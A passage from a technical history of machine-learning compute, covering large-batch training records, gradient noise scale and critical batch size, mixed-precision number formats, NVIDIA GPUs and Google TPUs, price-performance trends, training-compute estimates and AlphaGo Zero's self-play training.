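These methods set off a competition to shorten training time. Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, handled the difficult early phase of training by starting with RMSprop, a rule that adapts the step for each parameter, and gradually switching to the usual rule. A team led by Ying used 1,024 of Google's TPU v3 chips, and Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues (2019), in *Yet Another Accelerated SGD*, list that team's times among those of their competitors. All the runs in the table trained ResNet-50.

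| Team | Date | Chips | Batch size | Minutes | Accuracy | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-batch baseline of Goyal and colleagues | 2017 | 8 P100 GPUs | 256 | 1,740 | 76.4% | 232 |
| Goyal and colleagues | June 2017 | 256 P100 GPUs | 8,192 | 60 | 76.3% | 256 |
| Akiba and colleagues | Nov. 2017 | 1,024 P100 GPUs | 32,768 | 15 | 74.9% | 256 |
| Jia and colleagues | July 2018 | 1,024 P40 GPUs | 65,536 | 8.7 | 76.2% | 148 |
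| Jia and colleagues | July 2018 | 2,048 P40 GPUs | 65,536 | 6.6 | 75.8% | 225 |
| Ying and colleagues | Nov. 2018 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 32,768 | 2.2 | 76.3% | 38 |
| Ying and colleagues | Nov. 2018 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 65,536 | 1.8 | 75.2% | 31 |

Some of the speed came with lower accuracy. Akiba and colleagues reached 74.9%, which they call comparable to earlier results. That is 1.4 points below Goyal and colleagues' figure, while repeated runs varied by only about 0.1 points. Ying's team saved 24 seconds by doubling the batch but lost about a point of accuracy.

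Yamazaki and colleagues cut ImageNet training time to 74.7 seconds in 2019, using 2,048 GPUs and batches of 81,920 images. At that batch size, one pass through the dataset takes only 16 updates, and the whole run took 1,440. With larger batches, accuracy fell below the 74.9% that the MLPerf speed benchmark required.

### The same compute in less time

None of these runs needed more training compute than the slow one. Jia and colleagues count 4 billion operations in a forward pass of ResNet-50, apparently treating a multiplication and the addition after it as one. By OpenAI's method, that comes to 24 billion FLOP per training image and 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for 90 passes, or 0.03 pfs-days, whether the run takes 29 hours or two minutes. The three runs on P100 cards took nearly the same number of GPU-hours, although training time fell by a factor of 116. The lower chip-hours further down the table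 come from other chips and number formats.

The records mattered for larger runs because researchers limit how long they will wait for a result. If the limit is two weeks, 8 P100 cards can perform about 0.4 pfs-days of training at the speeds in the table, and 1,024 cards can perform about 43. A laboratory that could afford 1,024 cards could now use them all on one network, if that network also trained well with batches of 32,768. Architecture search and self-play depend less on large batches, because they consist of many separate training runs or games that can be done in parallel.

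### The gradient noise scale

A laboratory planning such a run would want to know the useful batch size in advance. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) derived an estimate of it from the noise in the gradient.

Take one parameter again. Let G be the true gradient, σ² the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, and h the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the parameter moves. The gradient of a batch of B examples has variance σ²/B. With a learning rate ε, one update changes the error on average by

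−εG² + ½ε²h(G² + σ²/B)

The first term is progress and the second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. Choosing the ε that makes the sum as low as possible gives

progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + (σ²/G²)/B)

The ratio σ²/G² is the gradient noise scale. For a whole network, it becomes

noise scale = tr(Σ) ÷ |G|²

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the gradient's components and |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient. A more exact version weights both by curvature but takes more work to compute.

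If the noise scale is 1,000, a batch of 100 gives 9% of the maximum progress per update, a batch of 1,000 gives 50%, and a batch of 10,000 gives 91%. The best learning rate follows the same curve, growing almost in proportion to batch size when batches are small and leveling off near the noise scale, so the linear rule must fail at large batch sizes.

Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of updates S and the number of examples processed E:

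(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest number of updates that can reach a given performance, and E_min is the smallest number of examples that can do so. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, and the theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale.

| Batch size relative to critical | Updates relative to minimum | Examples relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
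| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Compute is proportional to the number of examples processed, so increasing the batch size from the critical value to ten times that value saves 45% of the updates but uses 5.5 times the compute. Extra parallelism adds almost no compute only when the batch size is well below the critical value.

Measuring the noise scale takes little extra computation in data-parallel training. The squared length of a batch's gradient is on average |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Each processor can compute the length of its own gradient before the all-reduce and that of the combined gradient afterwards, which gives two equations for the two unknowns, |G|² and tr(Σ).

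McCandlish and colleagues compared these estimates with critical batch sizes from full training runs at many batch sizes. The table gives averages over a run.

| Task | Critical batch size | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing images of house numbers | 40 | 2 |
| MNIST digits | 200 | 900 |
| ImageNet photographs | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Predicting text (tokens, or pieces of words) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
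| Atari games (frames) | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one (frames) | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The estimate is too low by a factor of 20 for the first task and by a factor of 10 for the video game Dota 2. Usable batch sizes differ by a factor of 75,000 across tasks, so the estimate can still separate tasks that can use a few dozen examples at a time from those that can use millions, but a tenfold error is large when deciding how many chips to buy.

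The critical size also grows during training. On ImageNet, it starts at about 1,000. As the network improves, the true gradient shrinks while the differences between examples stay about as large, so the noise scale rises. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) reported a result consistent with this in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*. They trained ResNet-50 with batches of 8,192 for 30 passes and 16,384 after that, and reached 76.1% accuracy in under 30 minutes. Using 16,384 throughout took 22 minutes but reached only 75.0%.

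### What the large measurement found

Shallue and colleagues measured the limit directly, without using a theory of noise. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, data set and training algorithm. For each batch size, they retuned the settings and counted the updates needed to reach a fixed error on new examples.

In every case, doubling the batch at first halved the number of updates needed, then helped less and less, and finally did not help at all. The halving stopped at batch sizes between 16 and 8,192, depending on the combination, and the largest useful batch was between about 512 and 65,536. This matches the smooth trade-off that McCandlish and colleagues described. Both groups also found that the size of the data set does not determine the limit in any simple way.

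They differ on what does determine it. McCandlish and colleagues attribute it mainly to the task and how far training has progressed. Shallue and colleagues found that the network and the training algorithm often mattered more than the data. Momentum, for example, adds a fading share of earlier updates to each new one. On a small image network, it moved the end of the first phase from batches of 16 examples to batches of 256. The simple noise scale does not include the training algorithm, so it cannot explain this shift.

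The groups also disagree about learning rates. McCandlish and colleagues found that, with plain gradient descent or momentum, the best rate followed their formula, though less closely than the trade-off curve did. Shallue and colleagues found no rule that held across all their cases, and in some the best rate fell as the batch grew. They recommend retuning everything after each change in batch size, which is hardly practical when a laboratory can afford only one run.

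### Language models

In two sets of language-model measurements from 2025, cited in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), the critical batch size grew with the amount of training data and hardly depended on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports the same pattern. McCandlish and colleagues had expected larger models to tolerate larger batches because those models reach a lower error.

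*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses one such fit to choose its batch sizes. For D training tokens, it gives

critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47

The fit gives a batch size of about 390,000 tokens for a run on 1 billion tokens and 3.4 million for a run on 100 billion. The number of updates also rises, from about 2,600 to 29,500. If the fit holds, a hundred times more data allows nearly nine times more parallelism but requires over eleven times as many sequential updates. Larger batches alone therefore can't keep training time constant as data grows.

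Papers define the critical batch size differently, so comparing their figures needs care. *OpenGNS* (2026) explains that McCandlish and colleagues define it as the batch size at which efficiency falls to 50%, while the work behind this fit allows an overhead of only 20%. On the trade-off curve above, a 20% overhead corresponds to a fifth of the critical batch size as McCandlish and colleagues define it.

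*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct test than the noise scale, which *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimator. The test continues training a partly trained model with several batch sizes to find the largest one that still matches a small batch after the same number of tokens. The critical batch size starts small, grows rapidly and then levels off. Developers therefore often begin with small batches and enlarge them during the run, as Meta did with Llama 3 405B, according to *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024).

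The linear rule has held up less well. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.56, close to the square-root rule that had failed on ImageNet. With the learning rate tuned, the final loss (the model's prediction error) varied by at most 0.004 between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. The fit above gives a critical batch size of 1.2 million tokens for the 10.4 billion tokens used in that training, so the limit may be somewhat higher with other training algorithms.

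Reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from scores on its own answers, also has a batch-size limit. The 2026 paper *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* reports that adjusting only the learning rate kept progress per answer nearly constant as the batch grew, until the batch reached 2,048 prompts with 8 answers each.

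## Chips and number formats built for neural networks

Larger batches let more chips share a training run, and each chip also became much faster over the same years. AlexNet trained on two GTX 580 gaming cards with a peak of about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s each. NVIDIA's V100, which came out less than seven years after the GTX 580, reaches 125 trillion FLOP/s in matrix multiplication, or 79 times as much. A factor of ten came from more cores, and the remaining factor of eight came from numbers with fewer bits and circuits that only multiply small matrices.

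### From the GTX 580 to the V100

The peaks in this table are in trillions of FLOP/s.

| Card | Year | 32-bit peak | 16-bit peak | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 1.6 | – | 1.5 GB | 192 GB/s |
| K20 | 2012 | 3.5 | – | 5 GB | 208 GB/s |
| K40 | 2013 | 4.3 | – | 12 GB | 288 GB/s |
| K80 (two chips) | 2014 | 5.6 | – | 24 GB | 480 GB/s |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.8 | – | up to 24 GB | 288 GB/s |
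| P100 | 2016 | 10.6 | 21 | 16 GB | 732 GB/s |
| V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | 16 GB | 900 GB/s |

The GTX 580 figures come from the specification page *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011), those for the next three cards from NVIDIA data sheets, including one from 2013, and most of the others from NVIDIA's V100 white paper (2017). The M40 is a data-centre card with the same chip as the Titan X, a gaming card popular with researchers. The comparison slightly favours the later cards, because NVIDIA lists them at a boost clock, which a chip reaches only when power and cooling allow. At boost, the K40 reaches 5.0 and the K80 8.7.

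Each core completes one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so the 32-bit peak is 2 × cores × clock speed. The GTX 580 has 512 cores at 1,544 MHz and the V100 has 5,120 at 1,530 MHz. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580* also lists the older chip's size and transistor count, which makes it possible to split the gain into factors:

| | GTX 580 | V100 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 5.8 million | 25.9 million | 4.5 |
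| Chip area | 520 mm² | 815 mm² | 1.6 |
| Cores per billion transistors | 171 | 243 | 1.4 |
| Clock speed | 1,544 MHz | 1,530 MHz | 1.0 |
| 16-bit numbers | | | 2 |
| Matrix circuits | | | 4 |

Only the first factor comes purely from manufacturing, where transistors shrank as the process went from 40 to 12 nanometres. The last two factors depend on the assumption that the V100's ordinary cores run twice as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones, as the P100's do.

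The factors grew at different times. The M40 used the same 28-nanometre manufacturing process as the K40, but NVIDIA raised the clock by 27%, added 7% more cores and removed nine-tenths of the cores for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but neural networks do not. The P100 has nearly twice as many transistors as the M40 on almost the same area. The V100's transistors are barely denser than the P100's, but its chip is a third larger.

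Peak 32-bit throughput doubled about every two years over the whole period, the usual pace of Moore's law. If the 16-bit matrix circuits are included, peak throughput doubled about every 13 months.

### Training with 16-bit numbers

A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs smaller circuits, but rounding can ruin training, as it did on the 24-bit graphics card in the 2005 experiments.

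A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. The table compares the two standard formats with bfloat16, which Google adopted for its training chips.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Smallest value at full precision | Largest value | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
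| 16-bit | 5 | 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 | 1.001 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.008 |

The standard 16-bit format can represent numbers somewhat below its full-precision range by giving up digits, but values under 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) become zero. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, a joint paper from Baidu and NVIDIA, showed how to train with it anyway. One update goes like this:

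1. Round the stored 32-bit weights, called the master copy, to a 16-bit copy.
2. Run the forward pass with the 16-bit copy and calculate the error.
3. Multiply the error by a constant and run the backward pass in 16 bits.
4. Convert the gradients to 32 bits and divide them by the same constant.
5. Apply the update to the master copy.

Multiplying the error is called loss scaling. Every gradient is proportional to the error, so multiplying the error by 8 makes every gradient 8 times larger with no further computation. A gradient of 2⁻²⁶ would become zero in 16 bits, but scaled to 2⁻²³ it stays nonzero, and the division in step 4 restores its true size.

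Narang and colleagues found that a network for detecting objects in photographs needed gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ to train, while smaller ones made no difference. Without scaling, training diverged. Scaling by a factor of 8 was just enough to preserve that range, and gave a detection score of 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in 32 bits. A large language model needed a factor of 128; without it, training went wrong, but only after 300,000 updates. Many networks needed no scaling.

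The constant can't be too large, because a gradient that exceeds 65,504 overflows to infinity and ruins the weights. A program can check for this and skip the update. Current software also chooses the constant automatically, raising it after successful updates and lowering it after an overflow, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes.

The master copy keeps small weight updates from being lost to rounding, which can happen even when the gradient is large enough to represent in 16 bits. Suppose a weight is 1 and each update adds 0.0001. The next 16-bit number above 1 is about 1.001, so the sum rounds back to 1 every time. After 1,000 updates the weight should be 1.1 but is still 1. A 32-bit master copy accumulates the updates correctly. When the team updated 16-bit weights directly in a Mandarin speech network, accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms, whereas training with a master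 copy matched 32-bit training. The extra copy takes up memory, but layer outputs take up far more and are now half as large, so total memory use still falls by almost half.

Long sums need 32 bits too. A 16-bit running total that keeps adding 1 stops growing at 2,048, because the next number it can represent is 2,050 and 2,049 rounds back down. Some networks therefore lost accuracy unless the hardware multiplied 16-bit numbers but added the products in 32 bits.

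With these precautions, six ImageNet networks matched their 32-bit accuracy without changes to their training settings. ResNet-50, for example, scored 76.0%, compared with 75.9% in 32-bit training. The speech networks made 5 to 10% fewer errors with 16-bit storage, and Narang and colleagues suggest that the rounding may have reduced overfitting. But in their translation experiments, repeated 32-bit runs with the same settings differed noticeably, so chance could also explain a gain of that size.

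### Tensor cores

The V100's matrix circuits are called tensor cores. Each one takes three 4 × 4 matrices and computes

D = A × B + C

in a single clock cycle. A and B contain 16-bit numbers, while C and D can hold 32-bit ones, so the core does the long sums at the higher precision. Each of the 16 entries of D needs four multiplications and four additions, so the core performs 64 of each per cycle, compared with one of each in an ordinary core. The V100 has 640 tensor cores, and 640 × 128 operations × 1.53 billion cycles per second gives the peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s.

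NVIDIA's libraries build larger products from these small blocks. To multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the hardware computes 250³, or about 15.6 million, products of 4 × 4 blocks and keeps the running totals in C.

### Google's first TPU

Google had started on a more specialized chip in 2013. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google projected that year that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing its data centres needed. The company designed, built and installed the first TPU within 15 months. The chip ran only trained networks, and Google bought GPUs to train them.

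A trained network usually works well enough with 8-bit integers, and multiplying two of them takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. The TPU has a 256 × 256 grid of 65,536 units that multiply and add such integers, which gives it a peak of 92 trillion operations per second at 700 MHz.

Reading inputs from a large memory on the chip uses much more energy than the arithmetic. The TPU therefore arranges its arithmetic units in a grid, called a systolic array, and passes data directly from one unit to the next. Each unit holds one weight. Inputs move from left to right, and partial sums move from top to bottom.

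For example, a 2 × 2 array might hold weights a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Given inputs x₁ and x₂, it should output ax₁ + cx₂ and bx₁ + dx₂.

| Cycle | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a computes ax₁ | – |
| 2 | b computes bx₁ | c adds cx₂ to ax₁, which completes the first output |
| 3 | – | d adds dx₂ to bx₁, which completes the second output |

The next example can enter at the top left in cycle 2, so all the units stay busy once the array is full. In the full-size array, the chip reads each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes NVIDIA's tensor cores as a slight variation on the same scheme, in which both matrices move through the array instead of one staying in place.

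On Google's own mix of networks, one TPU was about 15 times as fast as one of the two chips on a K80 GPU. The GPU ran in 32 bits with its boost mode off, and the comparison covers only networks already in use. Even so, the advantage was well below the 33-fold difference in peak speed.

### TPUs for training

Training requires more from a chip than inference does. Gradients vary too much in size for 8-bit integers, layer outputs have to stay in memory until the backward pass, and chips have to exchange gradients. The second TPU (2017) and third TPU (2018) kept the systolic array but used floating-point numbers, and they had fast stacked memory and their own links to other TPUs. Peak speed per chip rose from roughly 45 trillion FLOP/s in the second version to 120 trillion in the third, about the same as a V100.

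Their multipliers use bfloat16, which is a 32-bit number with the last 16 bits of its mantissa cut off. It keeps the full exponent, so it can represent a gradient of 2⁻²⁶ without loss scaling, but it is less precise. Adding an update smaller than about 0.004 to a weight of 1 leaves the weight unchanged, so training still needs a 32-bit master copy of the weights, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. *Approximations in Deep Learning* (2022) cites experiments in which bfloat16 worked for image, speech, language and recommendation networks. NVIDIA later added the format to its tensor cores.

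The links join the chips without separate network cards. The chips form a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges also connect, so every row and column is a ring, which suits ring all-reduce. A single ring of 1,024 chips needs 2,046 rounds to combine gradients, but a 32 × 32 grid can do it in 124 rounds, first along the rows and then along the columns.

### NVLink and the DGX-1

NVIDIA introduced its own link between GPUs, NVLink, with the P100 in 2016. Each P100 has four links with a total bandwidth of 160 GB/s, counting both directions, and each V100 has six with 300 GB/s. A V100 gets 32 GB/s over PCI Express, the standard connection inside a server.

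In a ring all-reduce on eight GPUs, each GPU must send 436 MB to combine AlexNet's 249 MB gradient. That takes at least 27 milliseconds over PCI Express and about 3 milliseconds over a V100's NVLink connections.

The DGX-1, also from 2016, is a server with eight P100s, which are joined by NVLink, plus two ordinary processors and four InfiniBand adapters. Its GPUs have a combined 16-bit peak of 170 trillion FLOP/s. A 2017 version with eight V100s has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it would perform one pfs-day if it ran at full speed for a day. It cost $149,000, according to HEXUS.

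Data moved much more slowly between servers than within them. Each DGX-1's four InfiniBand adapters carried 50 GB/s in each direction, or about 6 GB/s per GPU, whereas each P100 could send 80 GB/s over NVLink. Programs that ran across several DGX-1s therefore performed best when they added up gradients within each server before exchanging them between servers.

### Peak speed and real speed

NVIDIA's own figures show that a chip's gain in peak speed can be much larger than its gain in practice. The V100's tensor cores have 12 times the peak speed of the P100's 32-bit cores, but were a little over 9 times as fast in measured matrix products. Whole training runs on a DGX-1 with V100s were up to 3 times as fast as on a server with eight P100-generation chips.

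Memory explains part of this. To run at its peak, the GTX 580 has to perform 8 operations for every byte it fetches from memory, and the V100 has to perform 139. Large matrix products can reach these ratios because they use each number many times. Activation functions and batch normalization do only a few operations per number, so faster arithmetic hardly helps them. If matrix products took 60% of the training time on a P100 and these other steps took 40%, a chip that ran the products 9 times faster and the other steps 1.5 times faster would train the network 3 times faster.

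The first TPU was even more lopsided, with fast arithmetic but memory that delivered only 34 GB/s. In a fully connected network, each 8-bit weight is used in one multiplication per example, and the chip needed about 1,350 multiplications per weight to reach its peak speed. But one of Google's most-used networks had to return results within 7 milliseconds, which limited it to batches of 200. It ran at 12 trillion operations per second, 13% of the peak. A convolutional network that reused its weights across the image reached 86 trillion. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that memory like the K80's would have made the TPU about three times as fast on average, while a 50% faster clock would have made almost no difference.

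The gap between processing speed and memory has grown since. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the peak 16-bit speed of these chips doubled every 1.43 years between 2007 and 2025, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double.

Communication limits the gain in the same way. In the earlier example of 128 cards training AlexNet with a ring all-reduce, each update took 55 milliseconds of arithmetic and 73 of communication. Cards ten times as fast, connected by the same network, would cut the arithmetic to 5.5 milliseconds, but the whole update would be only 1.6 times faster.

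### Performance per dollar

Faster chips also cost more. The GTX 580 cost $499 at launch, or about 3.2 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The V100 version of the DGX-1 offered 0.8 billion per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic, about a quarter as much, and 6.7 billion with tensor cores. The GTX 580 is a gaming card and the DGX-1 is a complete server, but a laboratory that wanted fast links between its GPUs had to buy something like the server.

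In *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the research group Epoch AI used prices and peak speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to estimate that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For 26 GPU models used in machine learning research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, though Epoch AI suspects the faster rate is partly due to laboratories moving to better cards. Prices for data-centre cards are uncertain because NVIDIA did not publish them and left pricing to the server makers, as AIwire (2014) noted at the launch of the K80.

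Estimates differ most over how to count 16-bit arithmetic. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that the price of a given computing speed took 17 years to fall tenfold for 32-bit arithmetic, but only 5 years for combined multiplications and additions in 16 bits. Epoch AI found little difference between the two precisions and considered the 5-year figure unreliable because it was based on nine data points. However, a 32-bit trend misses the real jump in 2017 for laboratories that could use tensor cores.

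All of these rates are far slower than the growth of training compute. At a doubling time of 2.46 years, a dollar buys 4 times as much speed after five years, while training compute grows about 1,700-fold even at the slower rate that Sevilla and colleagues estimated. So cheaper chips can account for only a small part of that growth.

Price-performance has improved faster recently. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) estimates that it has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. This figure averages over all the AI chips sold in each quarter. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits per number, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long doesn't improve a chip's result.

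NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, an increase of 49% a year over nine years. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but its price in these data is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's profit. The training compute of frontier language models has grown faster than performance per dollar, increasing fivefold a year since 2020.

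## How much compute the largest runs used

Few papers from these years report how much compute a training run used, so most published figures are estimates based on a description of the network or the hardware. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez described two ways to make these estimates in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and Sevilla and colleagues used the same methods for their larger collection of models.

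### Counting operations or chip time

The first method counts the operations that the network needs, with 2 for each multiply-add and a factor of 3 for the two passes:

compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the data

AlexNet uses about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, and its training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images. OpenAI estimates that the training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in total, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

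The second method multiplies the number of chips, peak speed per chip, utilization and training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At 33% utilization, that comes to 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0058 pfs-days.

The two results are only 7% apart, but this depends on the 33%. At 20% utilization the second estimate would have been 0.0035 pfs-days, and at 60% it would have been 0.010. Four other runs in OpenAI's analysis came with enough detail to apply both methods (figures in pfs-days):

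| Run | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Sequence-to-sequence translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Architecture search | 22 | 31 |

Two of these figures do not match the inputs printed beside them. For the image network VGG, the inputs give 0.10 by chip time, which narrows the gap between the two methods' estimates. For the translation network, they give 0.13 by counting, which widens it. Neither discrepancy is large compared with the error OpenAI allows for, a factor of 2 to 3.

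Utilization is the weak point of the second method. OpenAI assumed 50% for Deep Speech 2, whose developers had reported 45% for a machine with 8 GPUs. Dividing the counted operations by what the chips could have done at peak speed gives about 60% for Deep Speech 2 and 24% for the architecture search. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* reports 30% to 75% for convolutional networks on single GPUs. Any fixed value can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two.

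The peak speed is not always clear either. For the K80, OpenAI used 8.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which the card reaches only at its boost clock speed. Using the ordinary clock speed would lower OpenAI's estimates for runs on K80s by a third. From 2017 on, the number format matters more than the clock speed, because a V100 is eight times as fast with its tensor cores as in 32-bit arithmetic.

Counting operations avoids these problems but needs a full description of the network. The units also need checking, because some papers count a multiply-add as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, recommends counting where possible. Epoch grades each entry by how far off it might be: a factor of 3 for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and about 30 for "speculative" ones.

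### The runs from 2012 to 2018

Epoch AI's database grew out of the collection by Sevilla and colleagues. The table compares the database's current figures, in FLOP, with OpenAI's from 2018. A dash means there is no figure.

| Run | Published | Chips | Days | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, images | Sept. 2012 | 2 GTX 580 | 5–6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| VGG, images | Sept. 2014 | 4 Titan Black | 15 | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
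| Sequence-to-sequence, translation | Sept. 2014 | 8 K20 | 10 | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Deep Speech 2, speech | Dec. 2015 | 16 Titan X | 5 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | – |
| Google's translation system | Sept. 2016 | 96 K80 | 9 | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| Xception, images | Oct. 2016 | 60 K80 | 30 | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Architecture search, images | Nov. 2016 | 800 K40 | 28 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
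| AlphaGo Zero, Go | Oct. 2017 | thousands of TPUs | 40 | about 1.5 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ResNeXt-101, images | May 2018 | 336 GPUs | – | – | 8.7 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-1, text | June 2018 | 8 GPUs | – | – | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT-Large, text | Oct. 2018 | 64 TPUs | – | – | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

The compute figures in the last column come from Epoch AI's list of models, and the chip counts for the 2018 runs come from its data on cluster sizes.

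Apart from AlphaGo Zero, the two sets of estimates differ greatly only for the sequence-to-sequence network, where Epoch AI's figure is almost eight times OpenAI's. Multiplying OpenAI's inputs correctly gives a higher number, and Epoch AI's figure is exactly five times that. The published system averaged the outputs of five networks, and OpenAI doesn't count the extra networks in an ensemble, so Epoch AI probably counted all five. Both count AlexNet as a single network, although the competition entry averaged the outputs of seven.

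When the columns agree, the estimates are not always independent. The 96 cards and nine days for Google's translation system describe a smaller run than the one in the table. Google's production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but passed through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. Epoch AI's 6.6 × 10²¹ is the unrounded result of the same calculation. The guess of 32 alone could make one of the largest entries in both collections wrong by a factor of three.

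OpenAI divides the period after 2012 into stages. Until 2014, most large results used 1 to 8 GPUs and 0.001 to 0.1 pfs-days. From 2014 to 2016, they used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and 0.1 to 10 pfs-days, and data parallelism gave diminishing returns as more GPUs were added. Larger batches, faster connections and specialized chips then increased the number of chips a run could use effectively. ResNeXt-101, which Facebook trained on 336 GPUs, used about 18,500 times as much compute as AlexNet. It used 168 times as many GPUs, and the remaining factor of 110 came from faster chips, longer training and any change in utilization.

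Some important results came from smaller runs. OpenAI estimates that the first Transformer, from June 2017, used 0.089 pfs-days, slightly less than VGG had used three years earlier. By these estimates, GPT-1, also a Transformer, used less compute than Deep Speech 2.

### Searching for a network design

Architecture search and self-play could use far more chips than ordinary training because the chips hardly had to communicate. In architecture search, a program designs networks by trial and error. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used a small network, the controller, to generate descriptions of image networks, including the number and size of the filters in each layer. A GPU trained each described network and measured its accuracy on images held back from training. The controller then learned from this score to generate successful kinds of design more often.

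Zoph and Le used 800 GPUs for 28 days to train 12,800 candidate networks. By OpenAI's count, training each candidate took 50 passes through 50,000 small images and about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a third of what AlexNet had used. Each GPU trained 16 candidates in turn, spending about 42 hours on each. For each candidate, the GPU had to receive only a short description and send back one score, which a slow office network could have handled. If the 800 GPUs had been training a single neural network, they would have had to exchange gradients at every update.

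The figure of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP covers Zoph and Le's whole search, so it measures something different from the other entries. Researchers usually train a network several times to choose its settings, but Sevilla and colleagues count only the final run. If Zoph and Le had tried the 12,800 designs by hand, the same rule would have counted only the winner's training, about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the whole search makes sense if the trained system is the controller, since it learns from the candidates' scores.

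### How AlphaGo Zero made its own training data

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that takes a board position as input and gives two outputs: a probability p for every possible move, and a value v that estimates who will win. Training repeats these steps:

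1. For each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which build up a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position not yet evaluated, and the network evaluates that position once.
2. The program chooses its move at random, favouring the moves that the simulations tried most often. It plays both sides until the game ends.
3. It stores every position together with the search's move probabilities π and the eventual winner z.
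4. Other processors draw mini-batches of 2,048 positions from recent games and update the network to reduce the error

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large weights

The network thus learns to predict the winner and to produce in one forward pass the move probabilities that the search took 1,600 passes to find. Using the improved network in the next games further strengthens the search.

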